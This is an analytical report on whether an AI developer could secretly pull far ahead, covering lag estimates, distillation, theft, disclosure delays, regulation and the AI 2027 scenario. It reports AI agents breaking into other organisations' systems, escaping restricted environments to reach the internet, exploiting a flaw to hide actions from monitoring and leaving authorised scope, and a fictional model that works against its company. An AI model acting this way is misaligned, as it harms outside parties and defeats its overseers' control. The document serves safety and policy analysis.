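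Outsiders can also miss an acceleration that shows up in internal models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published with a recent model, mainly because METR included newer models that nobody outside could use.

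### What a lag of a few months is worth

Multiplying a follower's lag in months by the monthly pace of progress gives a rough estimate of how far ahead the leader is in index points.

| Pace of the best models | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 15 points a year (since April 2024) | 3.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
| 29 points a year (Anthropic since October 2025) | 7.3 | 9.7 | 16.9 |

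When progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. At the old pace, a three-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. At the new pace, it means nearly 4 points, and a four-month lag means 5. If the whole field moved at Anthropic's recent pace, a four-month lag would mean almost 10 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

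Epoch's measurements of the gap in points are larger than this calculation gives. It found an average gap of 7 points when the lag was three months and 8 points when it was four. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes more than six months. The most likely explanation, which GLM-5.2 illustrates, is that the lag is measured to the first closed model that was as good, while the gap in points is measured to the best model available. The lead in progress may therefore be more than 50% larger than the table implies.

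A five-point gap near the top of the index could also reflect a much larger or much smaller difference in capability than a five-point gap lower down. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Anthropic's version of the index may not exactly match Epoch's, so the last row of the table is the least certain.

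Over a longer period, followers have done better. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At the slower pace of 8 points a year, that was a lead of more than 8 points. By 2025 the lag was about three months, or less than 4 points even at the faster pace. The lag fell by much more than half as progress nearly doubled in speed, as we would expect from Davidson's argument about copying. This was partly, perhaps, because more companies were spending heavily on open-weight models by then.

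The rise from three months to four, and perhaps to six or seven, suggests the opposite. It covers about a year and only a few models, so it could be noise. But if the leader has doubled its pace since October 2025 and its followers have not, the gap will widen quickly. Suppose the leader gains 29 points a year, the follower gains 15, and the follower starts 5 points behind. At first the follower needs four months to reach the leader's current position. After a year it is 19 points behind and needs 15 months.

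The most important missing number is therefore how much AI speeds up the followers' work. Chinese developers can also use AI, including their own open-weight models, to write code, but no published assessment of a Chinese developer is comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

### Published methods

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a gap closing. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had not published its method, which fits Davidson's view that the announcement alone helped others copy it. DeepSeek published both R1's weights and a description of its training, so other followers had much less to work out.

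Leading developers now disclose less. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so increase the danger. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had commercial reasons for secrecy.

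This is the kind of hoarding that matters for a decisive lead. Rivals now know that a roughly twofold speed-up is possible, just as they knew in 2024 that reasoning models were possible. If they reproduce it within a few months without learning the details, the announcement effect that Davidson describes is strong. If they are still at the old pace a year later, secrecy works better than he expects.

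### Distillation

Followers can also train their models on the leader's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through technical records and information from other firms. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US Congress.

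Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse and have asked for tighter restrictions on them. Several of China's leading developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. The number of exchanges is also poor evidence of how much the followers learned. To measure that, someone would have to train a follower's model both with and without the leader's answers, and only the follower could do that.

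Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Rapid releases would hardly slow a follower that had automated the collection of answers, though it would still have to train its own model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. If Kimi K3 was trained partly on the outputs of American models, it would have learned least about the tasks those models refuse, which include many requests to attack computer systems. This is speculative, since Moonshot might just have given hacking a low priority. If it is right, distillation leaves followers furthest behind in some of the abilities that matter most for sabotage and espionage.

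Developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes before answering, which is especially useful training data. Tom's Hardware says this has reportedly become a problem for DeepSeek. If distillation accounted for much of the followers' speed, their lag should grow over the next year. A lag that stays at four to seven months would mean they were probably doing most of the work themselves.

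### Theft, leaks and people who change jobs

In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. That knowledge is hard to use, because a thief still needs factories to make the chips and engineers to run the data centres.

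Some leaks happen without espionage. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. The weights were useful immediately, and many people built on them. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and outsiders copied it within hours. Competitors could see how the tool worked, but the leak did not include the model behind it. Neither leak gave a rival the best model available at the time.

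Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks examples of AI researchers returning to China from the United States are misleading. The head of Moonshot AI and the chief AI scientist of Tencent, another Chinese company, both returned, but of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for researchers to experiment with.

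These figures are good evidence against a general brain drain but weaker evidence that ideas stay in the United States, because one person who knows an important method can teach it to a whole company. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its models were within several months of the best. Following probably takes far fewer people than leading, although Anthropic's total includes many people who sell and support its products.

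### How well developers protect the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal a developer's models. They also defined five levels of security, ranging from keeping out amateurs to withstanding most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They concluded that protection against such states would take much more investment over several years.

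During those years, the models improve by 15 points a year or more. A developer that needed three years to secure its servers would end up protecting models at least 45 points better than those it had at the start, about the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of late 2026. But its older stolen weights would also lose value faster. A six-month-old copy is 7.5 points behind at the present general pace and 14.5 points behind at Anthropic's.

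The AI Futures Project is more worried about theft of training methods than of model weights. It thinks China could probably steal the "recipe" for training a superhuman AI researcher and could follow within a few months. A recipe is easier to smuggle out because it is much smaller than a file of weights, but it is worth little to someone who cannot afford the training.

### The chips that followers lack

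Qian considers advanced chips and memory the main constraint on Chinese developers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Much of the training data is public, so both sides can use it. The leaders' advantage increasingly lies in the later stages of training, which use specialised data and a lot of computation. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

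Chinese companies had partly made up for their shortage of chips by renting them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The American government tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If the restrictions hold, they will help to show how much of the lag comes from a lack of chips and how much from a lack of knowledge. A follower that lacked only chips should fall steadily further behind, even if it kept copying new methods as quickly as before.

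Chips will matter more if AI takes over more of the research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) were running at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, doing research and engineering. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the chips could run about 3,000. When people did nearly all the research, a small company could make up for having fewer chips by hiring exceptional researchers, but it cannot run more agents without more chips.

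## How quickly outsiders learned of and acted on events at AI developers

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computer systems. The dates show how long the developers took to notice these intrusions, and how long it then took everyone else to hear about them.

### From event to public knowledge

The table also includes three events inside OpenAI that mattered mainly to the company itself.

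| Event (2026) | When the developer knew | When those affected or a government knew | When the public knew | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests, from April | unknown | unknown | 30 July | Anthropic's announcement |
| A Google model enters three companies' systems during a test, May | unknown | unknown | about 19 September | press report, then Google's confirmation |
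| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI's email to a government agency, then the prime minister's press conference |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | by 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement |
| An OpenAI agent gets limited internet access during training, 20 September | 20 September | unknown | by 25 September | OpenAI's announcement |
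| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | during internal tests | unknown | 28 September | press report |
| OpenAI restarts training and internal use of its best models, 1 October | 1 October | unknown | 23 October | OpenAI's announcement |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced the attack three days after it ended. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so the victim and the public knew about the attack before OpenAI linked it to its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published independent reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

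The other breaches took longer to become public. Anthropic's announcement came up to four months after its first case, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases at the company in total. Google's case dates from May, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life), but Google confirmed it only in September, after journalists had found out about it.

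### Where 98 days went

The Medicare case is the best documented because Australia's government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister told the public two weeks later.

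Of the 98 days, up to 55 passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, at least another 29 before it told Australia, and another 14 before Australia told the public. OpenAI said it took time to notify Australia because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met in early September.

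The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the security flaw the following Tuesday, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. By then, an official had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement.

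AI could probably have shortened the first 55 days the most, by checking each run as it happened. Investigations, internal approvals and a weekend took up much of the remaining time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these slow human parts of a response to persist even when officials have good AI. If research moved twice as fast, 98 days would contain about six and a half months of progress at the old pace, and if it moved 30 times as fast, they would contain eight years of it.

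OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, many of those organisations might never have learned of this activity. The table omits incidents that nobody has noticed, so the delays it shows are probably shorter than is typical.

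In September, OpenAI set itself targets of publicly reporting incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Such targets could prevent another month of silence after a discovery, but they would not help a developer notice an incident sooner.

### Advances that leave no victim

A better model that stays inside the company creates very little evidence outside its developer's control, unlike an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If it had used only public information, Australians would have had no particular reason to find out about it.

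Developers rarely announce when they start using a model internally, so there are few dated cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety document it published with the model, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. More recently, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its best models after the incident of 20 September, and announced the pause within five days. It resumed both on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but announced this 22 days later.

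A change in the speed of research can stay hidden for longer. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025. Anthropic published its own estimate about ten months into that period, and METR published its estimate about 13 months in. Some of this delay was unavoidable, because nobody can recognise a faster trend until it has lasted several months. People with access to the internal data would notice a 30-fold acceleration much sooner, but outsiders might not.

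Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, considers this too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests run shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the most severe risks may come from internal deployment, when a model could, for example, tamper with its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already called for oversight of internal deployment.

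A safety decision can widen the gap between a company's best internal model and the models outsiders can test. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Keeping such a model from the public is sensible, but the gap grows if the company keeps using it. In this case the effect may not have lasted long, since Epoch AI has already tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

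### What employees can safely report

Employees are the most likely to reveal a hidden advance, and some have recently spoken out. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September after researchers had left the company and warned publicly about the technology. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, link their dismissal to how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes that link. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

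Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates.

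SB 53 would offer little protection to someone who wanted to expose a secret lead. It protects employees whose job includes addressing safety risks, which excludes most engineers who would notice a sudden acceleration in research, and its list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The report must also concern a danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who knew only that the company had moved five years ahead of its rivals might have nothing to report that qualifies. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and it is legal for a company to be far ahead of its rivals.

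### How long legislation takes

New laws could require developers to reveal more, but legislators need time to write them and usually give companies more time to comply.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 52 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 to 88 months |
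| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The figure of 52 months makes the EU look a little slower than it was. The European Commission's original proposal came out before ChatGPT and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Adding them to a law already under way was probably quicker than starting a new one.

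The EU has since postponed other parts of the act. High-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to come under the rules in August 2026, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law entered into force in July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the original act took more than three years. The postponed rules matter less for a decisive lead than those for general-purpose models, but they show how easily legislators can delay a law's effect.

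California was the fastest at 12 months, but that total leaves out a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months to bring a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI into force.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before its duties apply. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double about 4.5 times in that period, a 23-fold increase. A law written with one-hour tasks in mind would take effect when models could do 23-hour tasks. Task length would double about three more times between December 2026 and 2028, when Illinois is due to require audits.

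These laws work much faster once they are in force. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. But the breach was probably too minor to count under either law, and both require a report to the state rather than to the victim.

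SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office can therefore learn about models that the public has never seen. But it relies on the developer's own assessment, which is least useful if the developer is trying to hide something.

Authorities can act more quickly under existing laws. California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack. That is about one doubling, so the authorities reacted fairly promptly. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has also begun investigating several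 AI developers. But a lawsuit can take years to change what a company does. New laws can also take time, and Australia's government expects to introduce its own AI safety legislation only in 2027.

### Pauses

Developers can stop their own work much sooner than a court or parliament can. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its best models on the day of the September incident and resumed 11 days later. On 18 August it had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, about a month after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

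During the September pause, OpenAI tested its security by having teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

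An 11-day pause hardly changes who is ahead, since a follower that is four months behind and keeps working closes less than a tenth of the gap. In a takeoff, the leader would lose far more progress by pausing. At 30 times the usual pace, it would do 11 months' worth of research in 11 days, so a developer that believed a rival was close behind would have a stronger reason to continue. OpenAI also chose when to stop and when its repairs were good enough. Its quick response is encouraging evidence about a developer that wants to prevent accidents, but not about one that wants to dominate.

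### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic had begun by 15 October, 33 days later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and said the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy.

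Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about as much access as its own risk assessors have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish.

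OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Their access is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo has a team of six for four months, about long enough for one more doubling. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can, however, disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

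Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

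The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties. OpenAI and Anthropic can also choose who evaluates them.

Even so, embedded evaluators are the new measure most relevant to a secret lead, because they can see models and data before a public release. METR has already given outsiders an independent estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving. If that figure rose from two to ten, METR would probably be among the first outsiders to know. But it would have no power to intervene, and a developer could end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may not achieve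 much if developers give their findings little weight. A useful test would be whether a developer ever delays an internal deployment because an outside evaluator objected.

### The White House accord

The American government responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, 78 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, check those controls internally, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board supervise the work.

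The accord creates no legal duties. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies could comply while facing very different amounts of scrutiny, and OpenAI has already presented its narrower evaluations as part of its compliance.

On 3 December, the government and the companies set dates for some of the promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. If they keep to these dates, the main parts of the accord will be in place about four months after the signing, much sooner than any of the laws in the table.

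The accord covers models during training, so it could reach internal deployment. In June, President Trump had ordered an older, voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That process could not reach internal deployment as easily, because a developer could avoid the examination by never releasing its best model.

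### The channel between Washington and Beijing

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the two governments were still establishing the channel.

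On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert system or what would happen after a warning. Two days later, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. The United States had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips earlier that week, so the governments were trying to cooperate on accidents while competing over the technology.

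A working warning channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But the warnings would cover only serious incidents, and a successful research programme might not cause any. So either country could report every accident promptly and still conceal that its research had become 30 times faster.

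## War games, scenarios and forecasts

Some researchers have tried to work out how spies, journalists and officials would behave during a takeoff. In a war game, people play companies and governments and react to each other's moves. In a scenario, writers describe a possible future month by month. Both methods require someone to decide who knows what and who acts next, which can reveal a step that a general argument left out. Neither can measure how often secrets leak or how long a theft takes, because the writers, players or rules determine those values.

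Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first created in 2018, lets participants explore how AI might develop and aims to make them more aware of the catastrophic risks. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a specialist's interviews with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned from running it. Facilitators can compare how different groups handled the same problem, but three people's recollections are a small sample, and dramatic games are easier to remember.

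The rules of such a game also limit what it can show. If the rules give each attempt to steal a model a one-in-three chance of success, about a third of attempts will succeed, no matter how often people play. Players' responses to a theft are more informative if the rules leave them free to choose, although players risk much less than a real president would.

### What a theft does to the lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a fast takeoff. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, mainly because it is short of chips. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms, and has not released it to the public. China steals the weights in February. DeepCent then needs about a month to run its mixed collection of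 chips almost as efficiently as American companies run theirs. The stolen model does much of this work, so DeepCent can make use of the theft sooner.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind. Multiplying its lag by OpenBrain's research speed gives a rough upper estimate of OpenBrain's lead in progress:

| Point in the scenario | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's speed-up | Lead in algorithmic progress |
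|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026, before the theft | 6 months | 1.5 | 0.75 year |
| August 2027, after the theft | 2 months | 25 | 4.2 years |
| November 2027, if OpenBrain continues | 3 months | about 50 | 12.5 years |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | none | 20 or more | none |

The theft helps cut the lead in time by two-thirds, but the lead in progress still grows. OpenBrain's research was running only ten times faster than usual in June, so its lead in progress in August should be between 1.7 and 4.2 years. Even the lower figure is more than twice the lead in progress before the theft. The speedup applies only to better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up in the scenario, so the lead in total progress would be roughly half as large.

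The theft accounts for only part of the four-month gain. China also merges its companies' research, and until August a spy inside OpenBrain passes on new methods, including the design of the next model. With the spy gone and fewer chips than OpenBrain, DeepCent falls back to three months behind by November.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought China was about as likely as not to steal the later models too. In the version they published, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fastest connections after the first theft, and copying another model would take more than three months. DeepCent is only two months behind, so by the time a second stolen model arrived, it would be no better than DeepCent's own. A theft helps a follower only if it takes less time than the follower's lag, so security that merely slows theft is more useful to a leader whose rival is close behind.

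The lead might also stop growing because there is little left to discover. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that human researchers would reach the limits of a method after five to ten years. Research running 100 times faster would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. A follower two months behind could catch up soon afterwards, as Davidson expected, unless the leader had already found a better method or used its brief advantage to disable the follower.

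### What a leak does to the lead

OpenBrain's secrecy keeps most overseers out. It has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about models used only inside the company. The company also sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, because they might talk to the press. Rival American companies ask for regulation in July 2027, too late to persuade the president.

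In September, monitoring systems find signs that Agent-4, the newest model, is secretly working against the company. In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about it. This is fast for a leak, but with algorithmic progress at 50 times its usual pace, a month brings about four years' worth.

The government can respond quickly because it already has a contract with OpenBrain. It expands the contract, which needs no new law, to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee then votes on whether to stop relying on Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 in both of the scenario's endings, for continuing in one and for slowing down in the other.

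If the committee continues, OpenBrain keeps its lead over DeepCent but loses control of its AI, which eventually kills almost everyone. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain builds a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up within about two months.

The American government then restores the lead by shutting down the most advanced AI projects of five other American companies and having them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20% to 50%, which is five times China's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research is running 200 times faster than usual, and DeepCent's is running 150 times faster.

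In this ending, OpenBrain loses its lead for a few months because of oversight, which then removes its main domestic competitors. The AI Futures Project warns that such an oversight committee could use the AI to seize power for itself. The committee tries to prevent this by letting every member read the others' exchanges with the AI. But a government that intervened to stop one company from dominating could still create a more powerful project.

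The vote is a storytelling choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first, then added the other to show how things might go better from much the same starting point. They also think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, in which case the whistleblower would have no memo to leak. The story is more useful as a list of what a timely leak requires. Someone has to notice a problem, another person has to risk their job, and the government must already have a way to act.

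### How many people could still talk

Kokotajlo expected the number of people who know the important secrets to fall to zero once AI does the research. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives less extreme numbers for employees with authorised access to more than a tenth of the past month's most important information. At OpenBrain, this group shrinks from 2,000 people in December 2026 to 200 in August 2027 and 100 that December. The number secretly working for China, willingly or under pressure, falls from 20 to one and then to none.

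Dean initially assumes that about 0.5% of employees are compromised, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, and that the rate rises to 1% in 2026. Even 100 people may be too many for the leader to feel safe. If each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spy is 39%. At 1% each, it is 63%. Careful screening could lower these figures, but a foreign government would try harder as the secrets became more valuable.

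One spy could be enough to steal a company's research methods because they take up so little space. Dean imagines selecting the most useful 10 kilobytes of text, a few pages, from a month's research. He considers the company's secrets insecure if an attacker can get one kilobyte of that text, which a person could memorise. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Dean writes that stealing the secrets requires about a million times less data than stealing the weights, but his figures of one kilobyte and two terabytes give a ratio of two billion.

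### What security specialists expected

Dean based some of his estimates on polls at two AI security workshops, one in Berkeley in November 2024 and one online in January 2025. In the table, "top-level security" means the highest of RAND's five levels.

| Statement | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state will "most likely" steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030 | November 2024, 27 answers | 21 agreed, 4 neutral, 2 disagreed |
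| No AI company will achieve top-level security for its weights without legal pressure and government help | November 2024, 27 answers | 17 agreed, 5 neutral, 5 disagreed |
| If AI security were the government's first defence priority, with over $100 billion, a whole project could have top-level security in under six months | November 2024, 27 answers | 6 agreed, 6 neutral, 15 disagreed |
| If a state steals such weights in 2027, the American government will find out in under a month | January 2025, 10 participants | 46.9% likely |
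| If the government finds out that China stole a model able to solve every problem on a standard hacking test, it will urgently bring in top-level security within six months | January 2025, 10 participants | 32.8% likely |
| A group of 200 top researchers on an American government project will include a spy or coerced person, despite screening | January 2025, 10 participants | 51% likely |

The answers suggest that these specialists thought theft was possible and expected governments to respond slowly. Multiplying 46.9% by 32.8% gives about a 15% chance that the government would discover a theft within a month and have top-level security in place six months later.

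However, the samples are small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than most. The first question also leaves out much of what matters for a decisive lead. A single theft in 2029 would make the statement true even if the thief lacked the chips to use the model or the leader replaced it a week later. The respondents did not estimate how many months a theft would save the thief.

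The scenario makes OpenBrain harder to steal from than the polls of specialists imply. The specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would take at least a month to discover a theft. In the scenario, an AI monitoring system detects the transfer as it happens, and OpenBrain tells the White House. Dean bases this quicker discovery on the government's greater involvement in the scenario. The specialists also gave a 41.5% chance that a very large American data centre project, Stargate or one of similar size, would have top-level security before 2028. Dean adjusted upwards here too, so OpenBrain reaches that level at the end of 2027.

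The forecast of China's lag has held up well. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best Chinese developer to be about six months behind in mid-2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI official, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Tests of public models gave a somewhat shorter lag of about four months. These estimates support the scenario's starting point but hardly test its account of what happens once research runs 25 times faster.

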